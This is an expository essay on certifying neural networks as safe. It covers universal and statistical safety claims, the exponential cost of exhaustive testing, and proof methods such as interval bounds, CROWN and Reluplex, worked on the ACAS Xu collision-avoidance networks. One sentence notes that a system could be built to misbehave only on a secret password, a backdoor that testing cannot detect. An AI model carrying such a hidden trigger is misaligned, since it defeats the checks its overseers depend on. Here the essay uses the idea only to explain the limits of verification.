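# The cost of safety certification that does not rely on generalization

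## What a safety certificate claims and what it assumes

Safety certification is the process by which a manufacturer, an auditor or a public authority establishes, before a system is used, that it is acceptably safe. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices go through it. Engineers cannot test these systems under every condition they will meet, so they have to rely on theory for the conditions they have not tested. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood structures better.

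Nobody has a comparable theory of neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind most current AI. Developers adjust a network until it does well on a finite set of examples, and then expect generalization, which means that its behaviour carries over to inputs nobody has tried. Generalization works often enough to have made the technology useful, but it fails in places that are hard to predict. A very slight change to an input can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

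Certifying a system as safe means making a claim about untried inputs, and there are two ways to justify that claim. One is to cover every input, by testing or by proof, but the work this takes in general grows exponentially with the number of variables in an input. The other is to assume that the system's behaviour on tested inputs generalizes to the rest, in which case the claim is only as reliable as that assumption.

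### System, domain, specification, certificate

A system is anything that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, is a favourite small example among verification researchers. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied an early prototype that used neural networks. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers limited the time to nine values and the previous advisory to five, and produced a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as input and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system chooses the advisory with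 the lowest score.

The dimension of an input is the number of separate quantities needed to describe it, which is 5 here. (It would be 7 if the designers had built one network instead of 45.) The input domain is the full set of inputs that a claim is about. For one of these networks, it might be every combination of the five numbers within their physical ranges, which is an infinite set if the numbers can vary continuously.

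A specification states exactly which inputs the claim covers and which outputs count as safe. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the usual format, which pairs a condition on the input with a condition on the output. Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for ACAS Xu, and the 2026 competition still used them. One covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, flying towards the aircraft, with both aircraft moving at more than 950 feet per second. For every input in that region, "clear of conflict" must not have the winning score.

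A certificate is a claim that a system has a safety property over a stated set of inputs, together with the evidence for that claim. It is narrower than a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (2024) defines as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. A safety case may rely on several certificates and much else.

A certificate is only as good as its specification. *Spec2Weights* (2026), a paper on small networks that a language model writes on request, gives the example of an outdated tax schedule, where the certification procedure passes a network that computes the old tax exactly. Specifications can also be too strict. Katz and colleagues found violations of one of their ten properties in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to favour repeating their previous advisory.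 A specification about outputs also doesn't cover the consequences of those outputs. Proving that a network never scores "clear of conflict" best in a head-on approach does not prove that the aircraft miss each other, which also requires a model of how aircraft move and respond to the advisory.

### Two larger systems

Writing a specification gets harder as inputs get richer. An image classifier might take a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel (3,072 numbers in total), and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". Nobody has a formula for which arrays of numbers show a cat. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists this lack of specifications among the main reasons why machine-learning models cannot reach the reliability of well-designed conventional software. Researchers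 get around it by starting from a picture that already has a correct label. In one of the benchmarks in the 2026 competition, the specification is that the label must stay the same when any or all of the 3,072 values change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. This is precise, but it covers only very small changes to one picture.

A language model is even harder to certify. Its input is a prompt, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token adds a dimension, so a thousand-token prompt has dimension 1,000. The competition's text benchmark has only 30 dimensions because a language model first compresses each sentence into 30 numbers. The tools prove properties of the small classifier that reads those numbers, but not of the language model.

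Dalrymple and colleagues ask how anyone would formally specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person and the world, so the specification would need a detailed model of both. It could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of the network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

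The collision-avoidance network with 5 inputs, the image classifier with 3,072 and the language model with its prompt differ in input dimension and in how much of the specification anyone can write down. The second difference is easy to overlook, and more computing power would not remove it.

### Three claims of very different strength

Someone who calls a system certified may mean that it is safe on every input in the domain. Write X for the domain and S(x) for the set of outputs that the specification counts as safe on input x. The universal claim is then

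f(x) ∈ S(x) for every x in X.

A safety certificate for a set of inputs X rules out failure on every input in X, however rare or contrived, so a single counterexample refutes it. It places no limits on what the system does with inputs outside X.

A weaker claim is that failures are rare. This statistical claim needs something that the universal claim does without: a probability distribution D over inputs, which describes how often each kind of input turns up in use. (Reliability engineers call D the operational profile.) The failure probability is

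R = Pr[ f(x) ∉ S(x) ], with x drawn at random from D.

Nobody can observe R directly. A tester draws a number of inputs from D, counts the failures, and computes from the count an upper limit U, using a method that satisfies

Pr[ R ≤ U ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability in this last line is taken over random draws of the test sample. With δ = 0.05, the method gives too low a limit in at most one in twenty repetitions of the whole test. If U is at or below an agreed threshold θ, the tester certifies that the failure probability is at most θ, with confidence 1 − δ. Bensalem and colleagues propose a guarantee of the same form.

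The statistical claim allows failures in a share θ of all uses, so a system with a threshold of one in a million and a million uses a day may fail about once a day. These failures may all occur in one kind of situation, such as head-on approaches at high speed, if that situation is rare enough. The tester may even know of a failing input and still issue the certificate honestly. There is also a chance, up to δ, that the sample was a lucky one. Even with θ set to zero, the statistical claim would be slightly weaker than the universal claim, because a single failing point in a continuous domain can have probability zero.

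If someone supplies D as a mathematical formula, a tool can sometimes prove limits on the failure probability R without sampling. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this. The result no longer needs δ, but it still depends on D. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they have a failure probability even on one fixed prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds this probability at a stated confidence. The bound applies only to that prompt, so any claim about other prompts needs a separate argument.

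The weakest claim is that the testers ran these tests and saw no failure. This describes only past runs, but it supports a statistical claim if the testers drew their inputs at random from D, and a universal claim if they tested every input in X. Testing every input is possible for small finite domains, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out in discussing the remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that its title paraphrases. It is impossible for a network that reads continuous numbers. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient to prove the absence of faults in the neural-network version. Testing still finds faults, and *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls it crucial for critical systems while acknowledging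 that it gives no formal guarantee.

Researchers disagree about which claim to aim for. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue for a proven limit on the failure rate, because they think a universal claim is out of reach for a car or a household robot in an open environment. Bensalem and colleagues likewise call failure-free guarantees infeasible in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful about proof, but the difference is smaller than it seems. They rank verification methods in eleven levels, and the second-highest accepts any sound upper bound on the probability of failure, with a proof of zero failures as a special case. Both sides agree that a test record alone is not enough.

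### Three things that "relying on generalization" can mean

A proof or calculation is always about a model of the system and its surroundings. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe an assumption as the bridge from that model to the deployed system: if the model has a property, and the assumption holds for the real system in its real environment, then the real system has the property too. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery, and found that authors rarely state assumptions about neural components explicitly. "It generalizes" is such an assumption, and it combines three steps that one can accept or reject separately.

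One kind of generalization is inferring from tested points to the points between them. If the collision-avoidance network gives the right advisory at a distance of 1,500 feet and again at 1,600, a tester who concludes that it is also right at 1,550 is making this inference. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) avoided it. They trained networks to reproduce the lookup tables of two simplified collision-avoidance systems, compared network and table at every point of the table's grid, and stored the correct entry wherever the network was wrong. The combined system therefore agrees with the table at every grid point. As they acknowledge, the comparison gives no evidence about the points in between. An earlier study of the same design had checked whole boxes of the input space instead.

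Avoiding this step requires either a proof that covers every point in a region at once or a domain that really is a grid. An engineer can restrict the domain to a grid by rounding every sensor reading to the nearest grid point before it reaches the system. The domain is then finite, but somebody has to show that the right advisory for the rounded encounter is also right for the actual one.

The step from a random sample to the distribution it came from is the one pollsters take. It is the best justified of the three because the inequality for U above is a theorem. It holds for any system, however opaque, as long as the draws are independent and come from D. Tests that an engineer picks by hand do not meet these conditions. The European aviation regulator, EASA, includes this step in its guidance for trained models. According to Christensen and colleagues, it asks applicants for quantifiable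 bounds on generalization.

A certificate that does not generalize from a sample needs either a proof for every input or a calculation of R from an explicit formula for D. Somebody might write such a formula for five numbers from an aircraft's sensors, but nobody can write one for the prompts that people will send to a language model, so evaluators sample. *BEAVER* (2025), a verification tool for language models, computes a deterministic bound for each prompt, then uses a sample of 300 prompts per task to make a statistical statement about the distribution they came from. In a privacy test, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts were risky for each of five models. This result certifies danger rather than safety, but it relies on the same inference from a sample to a distribution.

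A certificate based on testing also assumes that the system will face the same distribution in deployment as in the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, Dalrymple and colleagues write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same operating domain. But human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and conditions would then differ from those in the test. The same problem arises when a system tested in a simulator is used on a road. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies language models used as safety checkers, is unusually explicit about this assumption. Its certificate requires the model's weights, settings, standing instructions and distribution of prompts to stay the same from certification to deployment. If a change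 alters the certified distribution, the bound must be computed again.

Sometimes the two distributions have to differ. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* names "generalization without room for mistakes" as the most fundamental problem in controlling what an AI is motivated to do. A tester cannot give a system a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe just to see what it does, so the evidence has to come from safer situations than the ones that matter.

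A certificate that avoids this step must make a claim that holds for every distribution of inputs in X. For a deterministic system, this is equivalent to the universal claim, because if even one input in X fails, a distribution that puts all its weight on that input makes R equal 1. A statistical certificate can therefore remain valid under some changes of distribution, if somebody specifies and allows for them, but not under all changes. Even a universal claim depends on the inputs in use staying inside X, which is why *Spec2Weights* requires a network to ship with a statement of its domain and a guard that enforces it.

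A proof over the whole domain avoids all three steps, while a statistical certificate avoids only the step between points. The open questions are how much work it takes to avoid each step when the input is five numbers, 3,072 pixel values or a prompt, and whether anybody would want the claims that are still feasible to certify.

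## Exhaustive coverage and why its cost grows exponentially

The simplest way to certify a program without relying on generalization is to test every input in a small finite domain. A program that reads a single 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, and a computer that runs a million tests per second can try them all in about 72 minutes. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, passing every test is as good as a proof, and the tester doesn't need to know how the program works.

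A second 32-bit input squares the number of cases, and the same computer would need about 580,000 years to test them all. The collision-avoidance network has five inputs. If each has 32 bits, there are about 10^48 combinations.

The number of possible text inputs also grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a short prompt of ten words could be any of 100,000^10 = 10^50 strings, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 10^26 times the age of the universe. Most of these strings are nonsense, but even if a tester could safely discard all but one in a billion billion, 10^32 would remain.

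Choosing tests more cleverly does not reduce these numbers if the tester has only the test results to go on. If the tester leaves out even one string, a system that fails only on that string has the same test record as a system that never fails. Someone could build such a system on purpose by programming it to misbehave when it receives a particular password.

### How many tests a continuous domain needs

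*A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) points out that, without any assumption about the function, a search for its best or worst value would have to try every input, which is impossible on a continuous domain. The usual solution is to assume that nearby inputs have similar outputs.

To make this precise, let g(x) be a danger score for input x, where higher means worse. For the head-on specification of the collision-avoidance network, g(x) could be the lowest score among the other four advisories minus the score of "clear of conflict". The lowest score wins, so the specification holds wherever g is negative. Rescale each of the n inputs to run from 0 to 1, which makes the domain a unit cube with n dimensions. The function g has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and y,

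|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · (the largest difference between x and y in any one input).

So L limits how fast the danger score can change. The tester wants to find the worst value of g to accuracy ε, that is, to report the highest score observed and certify that no input in the cube exceeds it by more than ε. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves that this takes at least about (L/2ε)^n tests. (He looks for a minimum, but reversing the sign of the function turns one problem into the other.)

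The proof cuts the range of each input into p equal parts, where p is a whole number, which divides the cube into p^n cells with sides of length 1/p. Suppose every test returns 0. With fewer than p^n tests, at least one cell contains no test. The true function could be 0 everywhere, or it could have a peak in the empty cell, with height L/2p at the centre and a slope of L on all sides down to 0 at the cell's edge. Both functions respect the Lipschitz constant and match every test result, so the tester cannot rule out the peak. Certifying to any accuracy finer than L/2p therefore takes at least p^n tests. Setting ε = L/2p gives p = L/2ε, so this lower bound is (L/2ε)^n.

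Nesterov calls the source of these answers a "resisting oracle", an imaginary opponent who answers each test and chooses the function only after the tester has stopped. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because every earlier result was 0.

A uniform grid with one test at the centre of each cell achieves the same number. No input in a cell differs from the centre by more than 1/(2p) in any coordinate, so its danger score is at most L/(2p) above the one measured there. This margin is at most ε when p is L/(2ε) rounded up, so p^n tests are enough. Benning, who calls the best possible method "essentially a dumb type of grid search", gives a more general version for domains of any shape, in which the optimal number of tests is within one of the smallest number of balls of radius ε/L that cover the domain.

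If L = 1 and ε = 0.05, then L/2ε = 10. Five inputs need 10^5 tests, which take a tenth of a second at a million tests per second. Ten inputs need 10^10 tests, which take almost three hours at the same rate. The small image with 3,072 values needs 10^3072 tests. Halving ε multiplies the number of tests by 2^n, which is 32 for five inputs and about 10^925 for the image.

L = 1 is also a generous assumption, because it means the danger score changes by at most 1 even if every input moves across its full range at once. If each of the 3,072 values could separately move the score by 1, and the effects added up, L would be 3,072 and the grid would need about 10^13785 tests.

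### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

The grid covers an infinite domain with finitely many tests only because L connects each test to the inputs around it. Behavior between the tested points is still inferred from the tests. L limits how wrong that inference can be, and the certificate is only as reliable as that limit.

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) note in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* that a tester generally cannot certify any finite error bound without an upper bound on the function's Lipschitz constant, because the function may have arbitrarily steep peaks between the tests. Without that upper bound, the tester can cover only a finite domain, such as the 2^32 values of one 32-bit input.

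Tests cannot establish L either. A tester can compute the steepest slope between any two tested points, but this shows only that L is at least that large. The function with a hidden peak looks flat at every tested point. The claim that the slope never exceeds L covers the whole domain, just like the safety claim it is meant to support, so it needs evidence other than test results.

Physics sometimes provides a bound on the Lipschitz constant L. For example, the temperature of a tank of water cannot change faster than the heater's power allows. For a neural network, an analyst can calculate an upper bound on L from the network's weights, but this requires looking inside the system and proving something about it. Some systems have no Lipschitz constant. A classifier's label jumps from "cat" to "truck" at a boundary, however close together the two pictures are, which is one reason to work with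 the scores behind the label.

Overestimating L is safe, but an estimate ten times too high multiplies the number of grid points by 10^n, which is 100,000 for five inputs. Bachoc and colleagues show that smarter methods have the same problem, since the number of evaluations needed to certify a fixed function grows like L^n as the assumed L increases.

### Smoother functions

A Lipschitz constant allows sharp peaks, and smoother functions need fewer tests, but still too many. Benning considers functions whose slope also changes at a limited rate. A peak must then rise gradually and take up more room, so the tests can be further apart, and the exponent in the number of tests falls from n to n/2. If the limit applies to the r-th derivative, the exponent is n/r. For the image, r = 2 leaves an exponent of 1,536. Measuring the slope as well as the value at each test doesn't help in the worst case,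 because the function can be flat at every tested point and still have a peak elsewhere.

These rates describe what happens as ε shrinks while n stays fixed. They contain factors that depend on n in unknown ways, and so for decades they left a gap: for a fixed accuracy, does the cost for smooth functions really grow exponentially with the number of inputs? Mathematicians call such growth the curse of dimensionality. Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2018), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions*, proved that it does. They studied functions whose partial derivatives up to order r are all at most 1 in size, and asked how many tests it takes to find the function's average over the cube to within ε. The answer is at least

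c · (1 − ε) · n^(n/(2r+3)),

where c depends only on r. This grows faster than any exponential, because n appears in the base as well as in the exponent. For r = 2 and n = 3,072 it comes to about 10^1530, times c(1 − ε).

If a function's average is too hard to compute, so is its worst value, which is what a safety certificate depends on. Anyone who can approximate a function everywhere can also compute its average, as Krieg and Ullrich (2026) explain in *Approximation of Functions*. Finding the maximum is practically as hard as approximating the function everywhere, according to *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019), for any class of functions that is convex and symmetric, as this one is.

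(These results concern methods with a guaranteed error. Random sampling estimates an average at a cost that does not depend on n at all, but it is poor at finding extremes. *Why does Monte Carlo fail to work properly in high-dimensional optimization problems?* (2016) gives a simple function of 15 variables for which the chance of finding the true minimum is of the order of 10^−15.)

The number of tests needed may grow exponentially even when the function is infinitely smooth. Krieg and Ullrich report a result by Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski about functions whose partial derivatives of every order are at most 1. Approximating such a function everywhere, to any error below 1, takes at least 2^(n/2) tests for even n, or about 10^462 for the image.

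The proof compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. The n inputs are grouped into n/2 pairs, and the two inputs in each pair are added. Each selection of pairs then gives one product, the product of its pairs' sums. There are 2^(n/2) such products, so a weighted sum of them has 2^(n/2) free coefficients. Requiring this function to be 0 at a tested point gives one linear equation in the coefficients. If there are fewer tests than coefficients, some choice of coefficients satisfies all the equations without making the function 0 everywhere. Scaled to a maximum size of 1, that function still belongs to the smooth class, and every test of it returns 0.

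Krieg and Ullrich point out that smoothness can help. The exponential growth disappears if the limit applies to a weighted sum of all derivatives of each order, instead of to each derivative separately. But the conditions can be very demanding. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2018), by Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, shows when limiting the Lipschitz constant is enough by itself to avoid exponential growth when integrating over the unit cube. The constant, measured by straight-line distance, has to shrink faster than 1/√n as the dimension n grows. The cube's diagonal has length √n, so the difference between a function's highest and lowest values must shrink towards zero, which makes the function almost constant in high dimensions.

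### What a safety margin buys

The figure (L/2ε)^n is for the hardest functions with Lipschitz constant L. Bachoc and colleagues found the cost for each function separately. Their certified algorithms choose test points one at a time. After each test, the algorithm names the best point so far and states how far its value could be from the true maximum, for any function that fits the results and the assumed L. It stops when this possible error is at most ε. The number of tests this takes is roughly proportional to

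∫ dx / (max g − g(x) + ε)^n,

where the integral runs over the whole domain. "Roughly" covers a logarithmic factor and constants that themselves depend exponentially on n, and the result assumes that the L in use is somewhat larger than the true one, which in practice it nearly always is. Mathematicians had known half of this result for functions of one variable since 1991.

The formula adds up the number of tests needed around each point x. If a test at x returns a value far below the maximum, then g, which can rise only at rate L, cannot reach the maximum anywhere near x, and the tester can skip a large region. Where g is close to its maximum, each test covers only a small region with a radius of about ε/L. The number of regions needed to fill a given volume grows as the n-th power of 1/radius, which is where the exponent comes from. Bachoc and colleagues show that a form of branch and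 bound, which keeps subdividing whichever cell could still contain the highest value, needs close to this number of tests.

One example is a function g from nuclear engineering that returns a multiplication factor, where a higher factor means a greater hazard. Safety authorities may require a certified bound on its worst case. They usually set a limit T and need to know that g stays below it, but don't need the exact maximum. The safety margin is m = T − max g, so certifying the maximum with ε = m is enough. The denominator in the integral then becomes (T − g(x))^n, so the cost depends on how far g is below T at each point of the domain.

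If the margin is the same everywhere, the grid needs (L/2m)^n tests, with L/2m rounded up to a whole number. For L = 1 this gives:

| Safety margin | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100,000 | 10^10 | 10^3072 |
| 0.1 | 3,125 | 9.8 million | about 10^2147 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 1,024 | about 10^925 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A wider margin reduces the base but does not change the exponent. With ten inputs, doubling the margin from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts testing from three hours to ten seconds. For the image, the same change removes more than 900 zeros from the number of tests, but the task remains impossible.

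The last row avoids exponential growth only because of the value of L. If the score can change by at most 1 across the cube, it can differ from its value at the centre by at most 0.5, so one test is enough when the margin is 0.5. A margin even slightly below 0.5 requires 2^n tests. Each test then covers less than half a unit in each direction, and any two of the cube's 2^n corners are a full unit apart in some coordinate, so every corner needs its own test.

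The number of tests also stays enormous when the margin is narrow only in a small part of the domain. If 1% of the image domain has a margin of 0.05 and the rest is far from the limit, that 1% alone still needs about 10^3070 tests. A region with the same margin that spans half the range of every input is a far smaller share of the volume, but it still needs 5^3072 tests, or about 10^2147.

### Are real systems worst cases?

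Nobody expects a real system to be flat everywhere except for one hidden peak, so it is reasonable to ask whether the bound matters in practice. Benning raises this objection about neural network training, which searches for good values of millions of parameters and works even though classical theory suggests it should be hopeless. Every test of the functions behind the lower bound returns zero, so the searcher learns nothing, but a randomly chosen function is unlikely to behave like that. Benning therefore replaces the worst case with a probability distribution over functions. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) also remarks that functions from real-life problems often have more structure and are much better behaved.

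This is a good answer for training, where the developer only has to find parameters that work well. Certification is different, because the tester has to exclude bad inputs as well as look for them. Bachoc and colleagues illustrate the difference with a constant function. Finding its maximum takes one test, since every point is a maximum, but certifying the maximum takes about (L/ε)^n tests, because the tester has to rule out a hidden peak. Knowing the function exactly doesn't help the algorithm, because the certificate must hold for every function that fits L and the test results.

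In Nesterov's proof, every test gives the same unremarkable result, so the record is unhelpful. Testers hope for the same record from a safe system. A test campaign that finds nothing wrong is therefore close to the worst case for certification, no matter how ordinary the system is.

Krieg and Ullrich answer the objection in general terms. Most applications involve only one function, but it is unknown, and what is known about it in advance defines a class of functions that it could be. The worst-case error over that class is the smallest error that anyone can guarantee from that knowledge. So a certifier who finds the worst case too pessimistic has to specify a narrower class and show that the system belongs to it. The no-free-lunch theorem in learning theory rests on a similar point, that results on tested inputs imply nothing about untested ones without some assumption about the function.

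Krieg and Ullrich list several such descriptions that remove the exponential growth, at least for some measures of error. For example, the function may be a sum of terms that each involve only a few inputs, or a product of functions of one input each, or the inputs may matter less and less in a known order. *A dimensionality reduction technique for unconstrained global optimization of functions* (2020) deals with functions that vary only along a few directions, and mentions climate models and the tuning of neural networks as areas where researchers have found them. If only 5 of the 3,072 inputs affect the danger score, and the tester knows which, the grid for L = 1 and ε = 0.05 shrinks from 10^3072 tests to 100,000. Some of these results control only the average error, which can be small even when the error on a narrow peak is large.

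Structure in the domain may also lower the cost. In Benning's covering argument, the cost depends on the dimension of the set of inputs that the certificate covers, which can be much lower than the number of coordinates. Photographs of real scenes may well fill only a lower-dimensional part of the space of all pixel arrays. But somebody would have to specify that part exactly, and the certificate would not apply to a picture slightly outside it, such as a photograph with a little noise added.

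A probability distribution over functions is an assumption of the same kind. Benning calls the choice of distribution perhaps the most significant challenge of the approach. The probability that a certificate holds would depend on this choice, and the certifier would have to justify treating the system as a typical draw from that distribution.

Tests alone cannot establish any of these assumptions, just as they cannot establish the Lipschitz constant. A function can depend on only 5 of its 3,072 inputs at every tested point and still depend on the others in an untested cell. The evidence has to come from how the system is built. An engineer can guarantee that a component depends on only 5 inputs by not connecting the other 3,067 to it. For a trained network that reads all 3,072, somebody has to derive the property from the weights.

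## Proofs about a neural network that cover infinitely many inputs

Testing a network shows only what it returns for the inputs tried. A verifier is a program that uses the network's weights, the numbers set by training, to prove what the network can return for every input in a region, without testing any of them.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved a small program correct by proving a fact about each instruction and combining these facts. Neural networks suit this approach because they are long chains of simple arithmetic. Most steps multiply numbers by weights and add the results. The others apply an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

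### Interval bounds, worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

Suppose that y is a danger score, and that the specification requires y to stay below 2.5 for every input in the square.

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each quantity in turn. Since x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, their sum and difference both lie between −2 and 2. Applying the ReLU to each gives a number between 0 and 2. The score y is the sum of these two numbers, so it lies between 0 and 4.

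Each of these steps is true for every input in the square, and none requires assuming a Lipschitz constant. The method takes about twice the arithmetic of a single run of the network, however many inputs the network has. For the image classifier with 3,072 inputs, this takes a fraction of a second, whereas the grid needed 10^3072 tests.

But the upper limit of 4 is above 2.5, so the proof fails. The network is still safe, because y never exceeds 2. If both units are positive, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, and neither can exceed 2.

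The bound is loose because h1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and h2 reaches 2 only when x2 = −1, so they cannot both reach 2 on the same input. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately and ignores that both depend on x2. In a deep network, each layer starts from the overly wide ranges of the layer before it, so the error tends to grow with depth.

### Linear relaxation

A verifier can preserve some of these connections by carrying formulas through the network instead of pairs of numbers. The ReLU is the only obstacle, because its graph has a bend at 0. Over the range from −2 to 2, however, the graph never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so

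max(0, z) ≤ z/2 + 1.

Putting this into the formula for y gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x2 cancels out, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. It is still above 2.5 because the line overestimates the ReLU. For example, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both units receive 1 and return 1, but the line gives 1.5 for each.

The CROWN family of methods applies this idea to deep networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a straight line above or below it, until it has bounded the output by a linear formula in the inputs. Finding the largest value of such a formula over a box is easy. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so a version called α-CROWN can adjust these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

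A unit is stable, and needs no approximation, if its range of z lies entirely on one side of 0. The ReLU then returns z if the range is above 0, and 0 if it is below. In the example, both units are stable when x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.4 and 0.4, so y equals 2·x1 and the bound of 2 is exact. All the error in the linear method comes from unstable units, whose range extends to both sides of 0. Smaller regions usually have fewer unstable units, which makes proofs about small regions much easier.

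### Splitting the problem

When the bound is too loose, the verifier can divide the problem into cases. In the example, it could start with the first unit:

- If x1 + x2 is negative, then h1 = 0, and y is at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. This case is finished.
- If x1 + x2 is zero or more, then h1 = x1 + x2, and y is at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which can still reach 3.

The second case needs another split, on the second unit. If x1 − x2 is zero or more, y = 2·x1. If it is negative, y = x1 + x2. The three resulting cases cover the whole square, and y is at most 2 in each, which proves the specification.

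This is branch and bound, as in the search for a certified maximum, but the bounds come from the weights instead of an assumed Lipschitz constant. The verifier can also split the input region instead of the units. If it cuts the range of x1 at 0 and 0.5, the linear method bounds y by 1.34, 1.8 and 2.4 on the three resulting strips, which also proves the specification. The French verifier PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and ReLU units for larger networks.

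The search stops when every piece has a proof or when the verifier finds a counterexample, an input that breaks the specification. If the limit had been 1.9, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would have been a counterexample, because y is 2 there. A verifier is sound if everything it certifies as safe is safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but not complete. Splitting ReLU units makes the method complete, because once every unit's case is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can find its exact maximum.

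### Where the exponential returns

A network with k unstable units has up to 2^k combinations of cases. If all 300 units of a collision-avoidance network are unstable, that is about 2 × 10^90 combinations. The exponent is now the number of unstable units instead of the number of inputs, but the growth is just as fast.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. A method that can quickly verify every ReLU network is therefore unlikely to exist.

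The proof starts from a famous member of the family, 3-SAT. The problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues turned the list into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. For a clause with the three entries q1, q2 and q3, one ReLU unit computes

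1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. The output adds up these values. Now take the specification that the output always stays below the number of clauses. A counterexample is exactly a choice that makes every clause true, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all 3-SAT problems. (A few additional ReLU units deal with inputs that are neither 0 nor 1.)

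This worst-case result shows that some networks must be hard to verify unless the whole family of problems is easy, but it does not show that the networks engineers build are among them. The 2026 verification competition used the construction as a benchmark, with 100 random formulas of 2 to 100 variables whose answers the organisers knew in advance. Four tools solved all 100 within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds, although 100 variables allow about 10^30 combinations of true and false.

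Verifiers avoid most cases because a bound can settle a case long before all its units are fixed, as happened with the first case in the example. Splitting one unit also narrows the ranges of others. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10% of the units, all the rest became stable.

A proof also takes less computation when the network has few inputs, although the number of inputs no longer sets the amount directly. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and 50 units per layer, and 50 flat boundaries can cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million pieces, far fewer than the 2^50 (about 10^15) on/off combinations of 50 units. Each later layer can cut every piece again, which gives an upper limit of about 10^38 pieces for all six layers. With 3,072 inputs, all 2^50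 combinations can occur in the first layer alone.

The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network is written. A benchmark called Relusplitter takes a network and a property, and rewrites the network so that stable units become unstable while every output stays the same. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it is true.

### Nine years of ACAS Xu

The networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu show how much practice has improved. They were designed to save memory. The original design stored its advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it would not fit on certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that could replace the table take up less than 3 megabytes, and each has 300 ReLU units in 6 layers.

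Katz and colleagues tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about the networks, allowing up to four hours per question. Two solved none, two solved two each, and the best solved three. Their own tool, Reluplex, solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds on each.

Reluplex treats a network as a set of linear equations plus one condition per ReLU. It searches for a counterexample with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and temporarily allows ReLU conditions to be broken. It repairs them one by one, and splits a ReLU into cases only after repairing it five times.

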